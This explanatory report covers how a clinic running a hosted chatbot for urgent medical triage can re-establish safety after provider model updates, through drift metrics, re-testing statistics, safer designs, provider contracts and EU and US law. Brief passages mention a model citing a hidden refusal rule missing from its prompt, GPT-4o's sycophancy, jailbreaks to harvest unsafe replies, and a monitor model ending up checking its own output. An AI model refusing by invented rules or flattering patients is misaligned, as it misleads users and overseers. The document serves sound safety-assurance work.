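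Asking the model for an explanation doesn't help much. *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes requests sent to the same model name by two routes. About one in ten refusals on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was absent from the logged prompt, which never happened on the other route. The caller couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service had supplied it.

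A deployer can make an alarm more informative by comparing decisions instead of words. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, sorts each response by its outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. It then measures drift as the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

Suppose the clinic keeps 500 urgent messages and sorts the replies into "call an ambulance", "speak to a nurse today" and "care for it at home". If 20 outcomes change after an alarm, D is 4%, and a clinician can read those 20 replies in an hour at three minutes each. The clinician may find that the new version sends more people to the nurse, which is probably safer but gives the nurse more work. If staff can't set the temperature, some outcomes will change by chance, so they should first run the old version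 twice and count how many outcomes differ between the runs.

*RADE* warns that D misses changes within a category and recommends scoring the answers for correctness as well. D stays the same, for example, if the old version told a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and the new one gives the same advice but adds that it is fine to finish dinner first.

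## How much of the old evidence survives an update?

Once the clinic knows that its model has changed or is about to, staff have to decide which old findings they can still use. Starting again takes at least ten weeks. Keeping everything would repeat NEDA's mistake with Tessa, when it used a trial of one program as the safety argument for another. Safety engineers look for a middle course with change impact analysis, in which they trace a change through the safety argument to find every claim that depends on what changed.

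### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide the work into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers recognise a change, find the evidence, assumption or requirement it calls into question, and trace the consequences through the argument. In the recovery phase, they choose and make a repair, which can cause further damage. If the clinic rewrites its system prompt to stop one kind of bad advice, for instance, it changes the configuration that all its other tests used.

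Doubt about a piece of evidence spreads up to every claim that rests on it, directly or indirectly. Doubt about an assumption also spreads down, because everything below the point where the writer stated it relies on it. Following these links identifies everything the change could have affected. An engineer then judges what it did affect, and should record the reasons for leaving the rest alone. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, found that such methods flag many more parts of an argument than a change affects, and that companies still do the work by hand, with errors and at high cost.

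Kelly and McDermid give the example of a reactor control system that must respond within 5 seconds. Engineers had calculated a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds and measured one of 2.4 seconds. When they found a flaw in the software used for the calculation, the measurement still supported the claim. The clinic also has several kinds of evidence, but nearly all of it came from the same model, so a single update can undermine the test result, the filter's catch rate and the estimate of the nurse's workload at once.

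Engineers can limit the tracing by building the argument in modules, each specifying what one component must accept and return. If the updated component still meets its specification, rechecking that component alone may be enough, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Providers promise a stable API format, but that promise doesn't cover what the model tells patients, which the clinic's other claims depend on.

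A provider's description of an update isn't a reliable guide to what the update affects, either. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) updated models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for narrow purposes, such as better medical answers, and checked which answers changed, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. With a common, efficient fine-tuning method, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were within the update's intended scope. For the medical and legal updates of their two main models, accuracy on other subjects changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though 7% to 13% of the answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong.

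These were the researchers' own updates, and a large provider may contain its changes better. But a release note about improved coding still gives the clinic little reason to leave its medical claims unchecked. Usama and Qadir could contain their updates by also training the new model to keep the old one's answers on other questions. They could then certify that at most 5% of out-of-scope decisions had changed. That would be a useful promise from a provider, but 5% is fifty times the clinic's limit for unsafe advice, and the certificate doesn't show whether the changed decisions are safe.

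### Sorting the clinic's evidence

When the clinic's provider releases new weights, some of the old evidence stands because it never depended on the model. Some tests still work but need rerunning because their results apply to the old version. Other material is void, and staff have to replace it before they can run the tests that use it.

| Evidence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of urgent conditions, and definition of unsafe advice | Stands | It comes from medicine |
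| Patients' opening messages in the test set | Stands | Patients write them before the model replies |
| No unsafe advice in 3,000 conversations | Rerun | It measured the old version |
| Checks that the model follows the system prompt | Rerun | Staff revised the prompt to suit the old version |
| Share of harmless replies that the filter flags | Rerun | The new version words its replies differently |
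| Scripted follow-up messages | Void where they no longer fit | They answer questions the new model may not ask |
| Filter's 90% catch rate | Void | Staff measured it on the old model's unsafe replies |

To measure the filter's catch rate on the new model, staff need a collection of that model's unsafe replies, which takes longer to gather the safer the model is. Testing the filter on the old collection would only reproduce the 90% score, because neither the filter nor the replies would have changed.

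A smaller change invalidates less of the old evidence. If the provider only tightened its own safety filter, the count of unsafe replies probably still holds, and staff would mainly need to check how many urgent messages now go unanswered. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, similarly recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation when core behaviour changes. But while a robot's maker knows which part it replaced, the clinic may know only that the replies look different, and then it has to assume the model has new weights.

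### What 300 conversations can show

Reading 3,000 conversations takes 150 hours, so the clinic may want to spot-check only 300. If all 300 are safe, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of unsafe replies, ten times the claimed 1 in 1,000. Even if the filter still caught 90% of unsafe replies and the nurse corrected all of those, the clinic could promise only that unsafe advice reaches patients in at most 1 in 1,000 urgent conversations, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the update.

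A clean spot check is also likely when the new version is much too dangerous. If it gives unsafe advice in 1 of every 200 conversations, five times the clinic's limit, the chance that 300 conversations all pass is

(1 − 1/200)^300 ≈ 0.22

With 3,000 conversations, the chance is about 1 in 3.4 million. The table gives the chance of a clean result for several failure rates.

| True rate of unsafe advice | 300 conversations | 1,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
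|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 0.7% | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost never | almost never |

The clinic can't tighten the bound by adding the 300 new conversations to the 3,000 old ones. The total would give a bound of 1 in 1,100 only if both versions fail equally often, which the new test was supposed to check.

The small test is still worth running first. If the new version gives unsafe advice in 1 of 50 conversations, a test of 300 will reveal the problem more than 99% of the time, and the clinic can then skip 135 hours of further reading.

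### Reading only the replies that changed

If the old version is still available, the clinic can send the same messages to both versions. When they give the same answer, they are equally right or wrong, so marking that answer doesn't help measure the difference between them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this to reduce the marking. In trials on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label, a median of 327 marked answers was enough in the cases that needed marking, compared with 2,906 when marking a random sample of all answers.

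A similar saving would cut the clinic's 150 hours to about 17, but Balachandran's guarantee excludes open-ended text that somebody has to judge. Two chatbot replies are rarely identical, and deciding whether they give the same advice is most of the work the clinic hoped to avoid. Usama and Qadir found that grouping requests differently on the chips changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's chat replies. At that rate, clinicians would read 330 to 630 of 3,000 replies because of computational noise alone.

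The comparison also depends on timing, because a clinic that notices a switch afterwards has only the replies it saved.

### When is "no worse than before" a fair argument?

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. That seems wasteful when the old model has a long, clean record, since new models are usually better than old ones. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say one could reasonably object that the rule is too severe. A small change makes the old record less relevant, but not worthless, and they try to calculate how much weight it should still get.

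Their method is Bayesian: an assessor starts with some confidence in a claim and updates it as test results arrive. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Salako and colleagues require only a few statements that the assessor can defend. They then search all the distributions consistent with those statements and use the one that gives the least confidence. For the clinic, the assumptions would be:

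- Each version fails independently from one conversation to the next, at a fixed rate.
- Neither version has failed in testing.
- The assessor has some confidence, θ, that a version meets a goal stricter than the claim, such as 1 in 10,000.
- The assessor has some confidence, φ, that the new version fails no more often than the old one.

A longer clean record for the old version can raise confidence in the new one up to a point, then lower it. This happens because the assumptions allow an excellent old version to have a successor just bad enough to break the claim, and the cautious calculation gives that possibility more weight as the old version's record improves. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience wouldn't support believing in such a pairing. The pairing is less far-fetched for the clinic, whose staff revised the system prompt until it suited the old version.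 Their work produced part of that version's good record, and a new version may not benefit from it.

The problem disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger assumption: however safe the old version was, the new one is at least as safe with probability φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this unconditional improvement. Let p be the claimed limit, ε the stricter goal and n the number of clean conversations with the new version. As the old version's clean record grows without end, the guaranteed confidence in the claim approaches

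φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

With no new tests, n is zero and the formula reduces to φ. However long the old record is, it can't guarantee more confidence in the new version than the assessor has in the improvement.

For the clinic, p is 1 in 1,000, and ε could be 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident in the claim, staff need about 1,730 clean conversations with the new version if φ is 80%, or about 830 if φ is 90%. If they ignored the old version and started with 50% confidence that the new one meets the stricter goal, they would need about 3,270. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 3,000 conversations behind the clinic's original bound, because the 95% here is a degree of belief in the claim. The savings from the old record are upper limits, because the formula assumes an unlimited number of old conversations and the clinic has 3,000.

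The clinic still has to justify its value for φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' clearest example of unconditional improvement is a safety system that gains an extra, independent monitor. Barring mistakes in the design, the new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed. A new model comes with no such guarantee, since Ma and colleagues found negative flips even in most of the updates that raised accuracy.

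A version with negative flips can still be safer overall, but when failures are already rare, an update has few left to fix. Suppose the old model gives unsafe advice in 50 of 100,000 urgent conversations. A new model can fix at most those 50, but it could give unsafe advice in any of the other 99,950. Failing in just 0.1% of those would bring it to the clinic's limit, even if it fixed every old failure. Counting failures also ignores their severity, so a version that fixes ten mildly bad answers about fever but newly misses nine heart attacks counts as an improvement.

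Salako and colleagues recommend basing φ on the history of similar changes. Ma and colleagues' results aren't encouraging. Accuracy fell in more than half of their combinations of prompt and update, although the models were old. The clinic could build its own record, but slowly. Even if it knew that none of its last ten updates had made the model less safe, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of updates are harmless.

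The argument that old evidence still applies is strongest when the deployer has added a check and changed nothing else. When the provider releases new weights, its general claim that the model is better does little to support that argument. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the learned simulators that robots use to plan, warns that "successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update."

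### Proposals for AI systems that keep changing

Lee and colleagues' continuous-evolution pattern is a reusable outline for arguing that an AI system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The deployer shows that the update went through a formal change procedure, that safety scores haven't become significantly worse, and that live indicators remain within limits set in advance. An audit trail records who approved the revised argument. The outline sensibly lists what to gather, but its test for worse scores is too weak for the clinic.

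Lee and colleagues word that test as "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version. Suppose the old version gave no unsafe advice in 3,000 conversations and the new one gave unsafe advice in one of 300. If both versions were equally safe, the chance that the single unsafe reply would fall among the 300 new ones is 300/3,300, or about 9%. This is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the new version passes. A version that gives unsafe advice in 1 of 200 conversations on average would pass this test 56% of the time. If the clinic tested only ten conversations, that version would pass 95% of the time.

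A bad update passes more easily when the clinic tests less. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that harmed one of 32 groups of users slightly more than the tolerance allowed, with 512 test cases per group. A rule that blocked updates only when it detected significant harm released this one in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence that any harm was within the tolerance released it in 2.6%. They deliberately set the harm this close to the tolerance, where it is hardest to detect, but the clinic should still use the stricter kind of rule.

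That rule can block every update when there is too little test data to approve a new model. This happened when Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, and it kept the old model every time. Once the provider retires the old model, the clinic has to choose between an unproven model and none.

Lee and colleagues use the stricter kind of test in another outline, for systems with no agreed right answers. Their example is a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with the AI and 3.0% with two humans. That difference is less than half a tender, too small to show that the AI did better, but the claim is only that it did no worse. The comparison applies to GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027.

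Dynamic safety cases rely more on live data. In Cârlan and colleagues' version, which Lee and colleagues summarise, software links each claim to indicators from the running system and alerts staff when a poor reading means a claim needs attention. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes similar systems in which monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation, and calls this continuous recertification.

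This can help people notice a change sooner, provided that the indicators respond to the danger. The clinic's most obvious indicator, the number of unsafe replies its filter catches, might not. In the earlier example, an update doubles the model's failure rate and halves the filter's catch rate. In 10,000 urgent conversations, the filter would catch nine of the 10 unsafe replies before the update and nine of the 20 after it. The dashboard would show no change, although the number of unsafe replies reaching patients had risen from one to 11. To notice the increase, clinicians would have to read a random sample of the replies that the filter let through.

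Chishti and colleagues focus on how a deployer decides whether to adopt an update. Their "production contract" is a set of rules the deployer writes for itself, not an agreement with the provider. For a coding assistant, the rules might require a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting every time and no security violations. The deployer groups its tests by risk so that it can see a failure in one group even when the average is good. A compatibility gate then blocks any version that breaks a rule until someone reviews it.

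Their trial ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Authentication and database functions stayed mostly stable, but structured output often broke. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A few runs are enough to catch faults like these if they appear almost every time.

The trial provides much less evidence about rare failures. At the same 95% confidence level, a prompt that passes all five of its runs could still fail up to 45% of the time, and one that passes all three could fail up to 63%. No number of tests can show that a rule of "0% security violations" is met, only that no violations occurred in the runs. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

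For a compatibility gate to work, the deployer must also be able to hold back the new version. With an alias or automatic routing, that version may already be answering patients when the test begins. Chishti and colleagues used Anthropic's web interface, which doesn't let users pin a version, so their trial could detect changes but not stop them.

Providers could do some of this work before release. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a region around a model's weights within which the model provably keeps a chosen level of performance, and confine updates to that region. They tested the method on tasks such as image recognition and hate speech detection. It requires the weights, so the clinic couldn't use it on a hosted model. It would also need a mathematical definition of unsafe medical advice, which nobody has.

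### Designs that depend less on the model

The clinic can reduce the work of re-assessment by giving the model less to do. For example, its own software could look for phrases such as "chest pain" in a patient's opening message and respond with a fixed instruction to call an ambulance, without involving the model. A model update doesn't change how patients write their opening messages, so the evidence for this rule survives.

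Suppose the rule handles 80% of urgent conversations safely and the model gets the other 20%. Under the clinic's overall limit of 1 in 1,000, the model could then give unsafe advice in up to 1 of every 200 conversations it handles. After an update, staff would need 600 clean test conversations to support the claim instead of 3,000, and clinicians could read them in 30 hours. Staff would have to draw those 600 from the messages that the rule misses, which are probably the vague and difficult ones.

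Restricting the model's outputs also helps. The clinic could limit the model to choosing a category, such as "speak to a nurse today", and have its software send advice written by clinicians. The model might still choose the wrong category, but it couldn't invent a dose or add a careless remark. Software can also compare the categories chosen by two versions, which makes Balachandran's shortcut possible. For clinical assistants that run on a hospital's own network, *RADE* recommends a narrow scope, frequent refusals to answer and referral to a clinician.

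*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that engineers in industrial control replay recorded faults whenever the model changes and accept the new version only if an independent validator approves its decisions, however it words them. The tutorial also advises treating the output format as a fixed contract, because a broken format is more likely than a decline in reasoning and easier to detect automatically.

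An update can weaken all of these designs. If a new version puts the category inside a polite sentence, the clinic's software may reject every answer and send every patient to the nurse. If the clinic extends its phrase rule to later messages, the rule depends on the model again, because the model's questions affect what patients write. A patient who writes "I feel odd" may mention chest pain only when asked, so the rule may miss it if a new version asks fewer questions.

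A second AI model can check the first one's replies, but the two may not stay independent. Suppose the clinic used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies and Gemini 3.7 Flash to check them. Since December 2026, Google has routed requests for both to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so that model would now be checking its own replies and would probably miss many of its mistakes.

An update can also weaken human checks. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British trains that drivers may learn to cancel by instinct if it sounds too often. The safety argument assumes that drivers respond to the warning, and that assumption can become false without any change to the equipment. If a new model's harmless replies triggered the clinic's filter three times as often, the nurse might start approving flagged conversations without reading them properly.

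## What do contracts with providers promise?

Good design limits the damage an update can do, but the clinic also wants its provider to commit to warning it before updates. The notice periods described so far, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, come from documentation pages that the companies can rewrite, whereas a contract binds both sides. The clinic probably accepted its provider's standard contract by clicking a button, and such contracts contain little about updates.

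### What OpenAI owes its business customers

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its standard contract for businesses, OpenAI may update its services periodically. It must notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces" the services' functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate, and must give 30 days' notice of termination. The version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the five-day limit, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

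A model can become more dangerous without losing functionality in the ordinary sense. If an update made the clinic's model as sycophantic as GPT-4o became in ChatGPT in April 2025, the model would still accept messages and return fluent replies, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it owed the clinic no notice.

Even when OpenAI owes notice, the agreement sets no lead time, so the email could arrive on the day of the update. The clinic's re-assessment takes ten weeks, but the clinic would have to decide after one week, before running its main test, whether to end the contract. If it chose to, the contract would end about 37 days after the notice, a month before the clinic could finish testing a replacement.

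OpenAI owes more notice of some other changes:

| What OpenAI changes | Notice under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Published prices | 14 days |
| Terms, if OpenAI judges that the change materially affects the customer | At least 30 days, unless the law requires the change sooner |
| Services, if the update materially reduces functionality | An email, with no minimum lead time |
| Services, in any other way | None |
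| Beta and preview services | None |

A customer that has committed to a minimum spend must pay the unpaid part immediately if it ends the agreement, unless it does so "for cause". The agreement doesn't specify whether leaving because of an update counts as cause.

### Does any term cover behaviour?

OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects", and it defines documentation broadly enough to include anything it publishes for customers. A customer might therefore argue that the warranty covers the safety scores in a system card, or the six months' notice that OpenAI promises on its deprecation page. A customer could have tried the argument about notice when OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1.

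The argument has two weaknesses. First, the warranty isn't tied to the documentation as it stood when the customer signed, so OpenAI could change a page and then comply with the new text. Second, a notice period describes how OpenAI treats its customers more than how the service performs. Apart from this warranty, OpenAI provides the services "as is" and makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output suits its use. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the main agreement, add that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. These terms would make it hard for the clinic to blame OpenAI for bad advice about chest pain.

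Anthropic's standard contracts promise less about the service but make it easier to leave. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), since replaced, do not require the company to announce changes to a model. The only warranties are that each side is legally allowed to sign and that the customer has the right to submit its data. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, its current contract for American schools, has the same warranties. Under both contracts, a customer can leave at any time, and Anthropic can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. Its documentation promises 60 days' notice before it retires a single model.

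A new model can also bring new contract terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to designate "Covered Models", for which it may keep and review customers' data even if it has agreed not to retain any. If the clinic's model were retired and the replacement were a Covered Model, the clinic might have to revise its privacy promises to patients as well as its safety argument.

Google's cloud contracts have promised much longer notice, with an important exception. In its 2020 terms, Google promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or any "material functionality", unless it provided a "materially similar" replacement. Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts* reproduces a version from Google's Cloud Master Agreement that promises 36 months' notice for "Key Services", with the same exception. According to its log of changes, Google revised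 the section on updates in October 2025, when it brought its Workspace office software under the same terms.

A single model may not count as a service or a material functionality. Even if it does, Google could argue that Gemini 3.8 Flash is materially similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro because it does the same kind of work. That would be fair for most customers, but the clinic's safety argument depends on differences between the two models that a court might consider immaterial.

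Buying a model through a cloud platform adds another company to any dispute. Customers who used Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service in 2024 also accepted Anthropic's terms, which made the customers responsible for evaluating the output. Anthropic now warns that changes to a cloud platform may materially affect customers, and disclaims responsibility for the platforms. After a fault like the misrouting of August 2025, a Bedrock customer would first have to find out whose system had caused it.

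### Who pays for a bad update?

Suppose the clinic pays OpenAI $3,000 a year, and after an unannounced update its clinicians have to read 3,000 new conversations. This takes them 150 hours, which costs $15,000 at $100 an hour. OpenAI limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so the clinic could recover at most $3,000, a fifth of its cost, and only if it proved that OpenAI had broken the contract. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

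The clinic's exposure has no such limit. It must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the clinic's application, which means covering OpenAI's costs and damages. If a patient sued both over the chatbot's advice, the clinic could have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own. The clause makes no exception for harm that an update caused. Anthropic's 2024 terms are narrower, requiring the customer to cover only claims about its prompts or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

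OpenAI's customers must also take most disputes to arbitration individually, so deployers with the same complaint about an update couldn't bring a class action.

### Terms that limit testing

According to Abraham and Bucknall, six providers have terms that could restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's mention it explicitly. They prohibit use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

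That case involved two direct competitors, and the clauses restrict a deployer much less when it checks its own product. OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop models that compete with its own, but the clinic is not developing a model when it counts unsafe replies. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* have a similar rule. OpenAI also advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching, so it would struggle to argue that a customer broke the contract by doing so.

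A company that sells a clinical chatbot has more reason to worry than a clinic that uses one. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT for Healthcare. Anthropic's clause forbids building competing products or services as well as competing models. If a provider with that clause entered the company's market, it might object to the whole product, whether or not the company tested it.

These clauses could also block one way of preserving an old model's behaviour. The clinic might save thousands of good replies from a retiring model and fine-tune an open-weight model to imitate them. OpenAI lets customers use its output to train classifiers that they don't distribute or sell, which would cover the clinic's filter. A chatbot that imitates OpenAI's model is not a classifier, and OpenAI could well regard it as a competitor.

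Cohere's explicit ban on benchmarking is riskier for ordinary deployers, because most people would describe sending a model a fixed set of questions and scoring the answers as benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". A deployer that uses either company should get written permission for its safety tests.

Some terms that have nothing to do with competition could hinder the clinic more:

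- OpenAI forbids customers to bypass its safety measures. Staff who pose as worried patients bypass nothing, but they might if they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) to collect unsafe replies for tuning the filter.
- OpenAI also forbids attempts to discover the underlying components of its services. Comparing two batches of replies shows only that something changed. Trying to extract a hidden system prompt after an alarm comes closer to the line.
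- Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* prohibit commercial use and sharing output with third parties, although they exempt listed models such as Gemini 3 Flash on the enterprise platform. With a preview that isn't exempt, the clinic couldn't send replies to an outside doctor for marking.
- OpenAI's agreement bars both sides from public statements about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, the clinic would need OpenAI's consent to publish a safety argument that named its supplier.

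Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. One possible condition is non-commercial intent, which a company testing its own product might not meet. Permission in the contract would be more useful to a deployer.

### What the US government negotiated

OpenAI kept its standard change clause, including the five-day window, even for a buyer as large as the US government. The General Services Administration (the government's central purchasing agency) approved the agreement for federal customers on 30 April 2026. OpenAI added a partial refund if it discontinues a service that the customer has contracted for, but retiring one snapshot while continuing to sell its successor may not count as discontinuing a service.

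The government did much better on liability. Federal customers don't have to indemnify OpenAI, and the agreement omits the rule that unpaid minimum commitments become due on termination. The limit on damages doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. A federal hospital would therefore be in a stronger position than a private clinic after a harmful update, but it would get no more warning under the change clause.

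A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal buyers includes a rare promise about model behaviour. Anthropic warrants that its services "are intended to operate in accordance with" their model cards, the documents that describe each model and its test results. If a model did worse than its card, Anthropic could reply that it had intended the model to match the card. The warranty would be more useful after a deliberate change that the card had not disclosed. The covert limits on Claude Fable 5 were a deliberate change, but the model's card disclosed them.

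Anthropic also agreed that changes to its usage policy would not bind a federal customer during the current order, unless the customer bought more services or the law required the change. If Anthropic stops supporting a country, the customer normally gets six months to leave. An earlier federal agreement with OpenAI similarly protected customers from material policy updates they hadn't accepted. These clauses keep the providers' rules fixed for an important buyer, but they don't cover changes to the models.

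### Tessa under a standard contract

In their public accounts of the Tessa upgrade, neither Cass's chief executive nor NEDA's cited a contract term that required anyone to re-test the chatbot. The psychologists who had designed and tested the original program could have done it, but they didn't know about the upgrade.

A clause like OpenAI's would not have helped NEDA. Cass described the change as an "enhanced" feature, and an enhancement doesn't reduce functionality, so Cass would have owed no notice. Because NEDA paid nothing for the service, a limit on damages based on fees would have prevented it from recovering any money, outside the exceptions.

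### A workable change clause

A deployer that negotiates better terms has to put them in the right document. OpenAI's agreement disregards terms that customers add to their own purchase orders. The order form, which both sides accept, takes priority over everything else, and later changes to the standard agreement generally don't affect an order form that both sides signed. A change clause for the clinic could contain these terms:

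| Term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The provider gives notice of any planned change to weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing, precision or tools, even if it is an improvement | Cass treated Tessa's generative answers as an enhancement |
| Notice goes to a named safety contact, who has to confirm receipt | NEDA believed that the original program was still running |
| Notice lasts at least 98 days, starting when the replacement is generally available in the deployer's region | The developer of the Canadian wellness app had no replacement to test for most of the notice period |
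| The old version stays available throughout the notice period | Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted only 56 days on the Gemini API |
| Requests for a retired version fail unless the deployer chooses a substitute | Google answers requests for retired models with other models |
| The contract names who re-tests, and the switch waits for that party's approval | The people able to re-test Tessa didn't know that they needed to |
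| The deployer may run adversarial tests, monitor for changes, share replies with outside reviewers and publish results | Current terms leave some of this work in doubt |
| If the provider gives no notice, it pays for re-assessment and loses its indemnity for resulting harm | The clinic could recover at most $3,000 of a $15,000 cost |
| The provider may make urgent safety fixes at once, but reports these and any faults within a day, with start times and affected requests | OpenAI's notice of its image bug in September 2026 left customers unable to tell which users it had affected |

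The 98 days are long enough for the clinic to fail its test once and repeat it. If the clinic still hasn't approved the replacement by then, the provider may withdraw the old version, and the clinic's requests fail until it approves the replacement. Without that limit, one slow customer could make a provider run an old model indefinitely.

The reporting duty has to cover accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. Anthropic couldn't have given advance notice of its serving faults in August 2025, because it didn't know about them. Once Anthropic found them, a customer with this clause could have asked which of its requests had gone to the wrong servers, and clinicians could have checked those conversations first.

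## What does the law require when a model changes?

Few clinics have the bargaining power to win a clause like that, but some laws bind providers whatever their standard contracts say. Three EU laws deal with updates. In the United States, the rules written for AI models come mostly from the states. Several of these laws have yet to start:

| Law | When it applies |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models released earlier |
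| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027 |

### Who is a "provider" under the AI Act?

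The AI Act uses the word "provider" more broadly than AI companies do. Its definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under their own name, even for free. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority.

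OpenAI is therefore the provider of a model. A clinic that builds a chatbot on that model is both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. If the clinic bought the finished chatbot from a software company, that company would be the system's provider and the clinic only its deployer. To keep the two kinds of provider apart, "builder" here means the Act's provider of an AI system, and "provider" still means the company behind the model.

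Most of the Act's safety rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, education and emergency patient triage. The triage category could well cover the clinic's chatbot. A system is also high-risk if it is, or protects, a product that needs an independent safety check under one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the one on medical devices.

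A company can become the builder of a high-risk system without changing any technology. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and uses it to rank job applicants. The company takes on a builder's duties because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. Schnurr finds it much less clear whether a company takes on those duties when its HR staff only use a general assistant to summarise CVs.

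The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). For now, a European clinic can rely only on the rules for general-purpose models.

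### Keeping the documentation up to date

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to write documentation for companies that build on its model, keep that documentation up to date and make it available to them. The documentation must help these companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act.

Annex XII sets the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, its release date, its architecture and number of parameters, the acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, instructions for integrating the model, and information about the training data. Annex XII doesn't mention safety test results, hidden instructions, filters or routing. (Another annex asks providers of the most capable models for test results, but regulators receive those.)

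A provider could therefore make its model as sycophantic as GPT-4o became in April 2025 and need to correct little in its documentation besides a date. Article 53 also doesn't require the provider to send builders the updated documentation or to publish it before the update. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules apply mainly to the model, while many changes happen in the prompts, filters and routing around it.

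### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with these rules. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Omnibus's preamble, published in the Official Journal, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

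Under the transparency chapter, providers promise to update their documentation when the information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. They also promise to publish a contact point for builders. If a builder needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, the provider must supply it within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

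If its monitoring raised an alarm, the clinic could use this promise to ask whether the provider had changed the model, arguing that it needs the answer to know whether the documented limitations still apply. But at 40 urgent conversations a day, the chatbot would handle another 560 during a 14-day wait for a reply.

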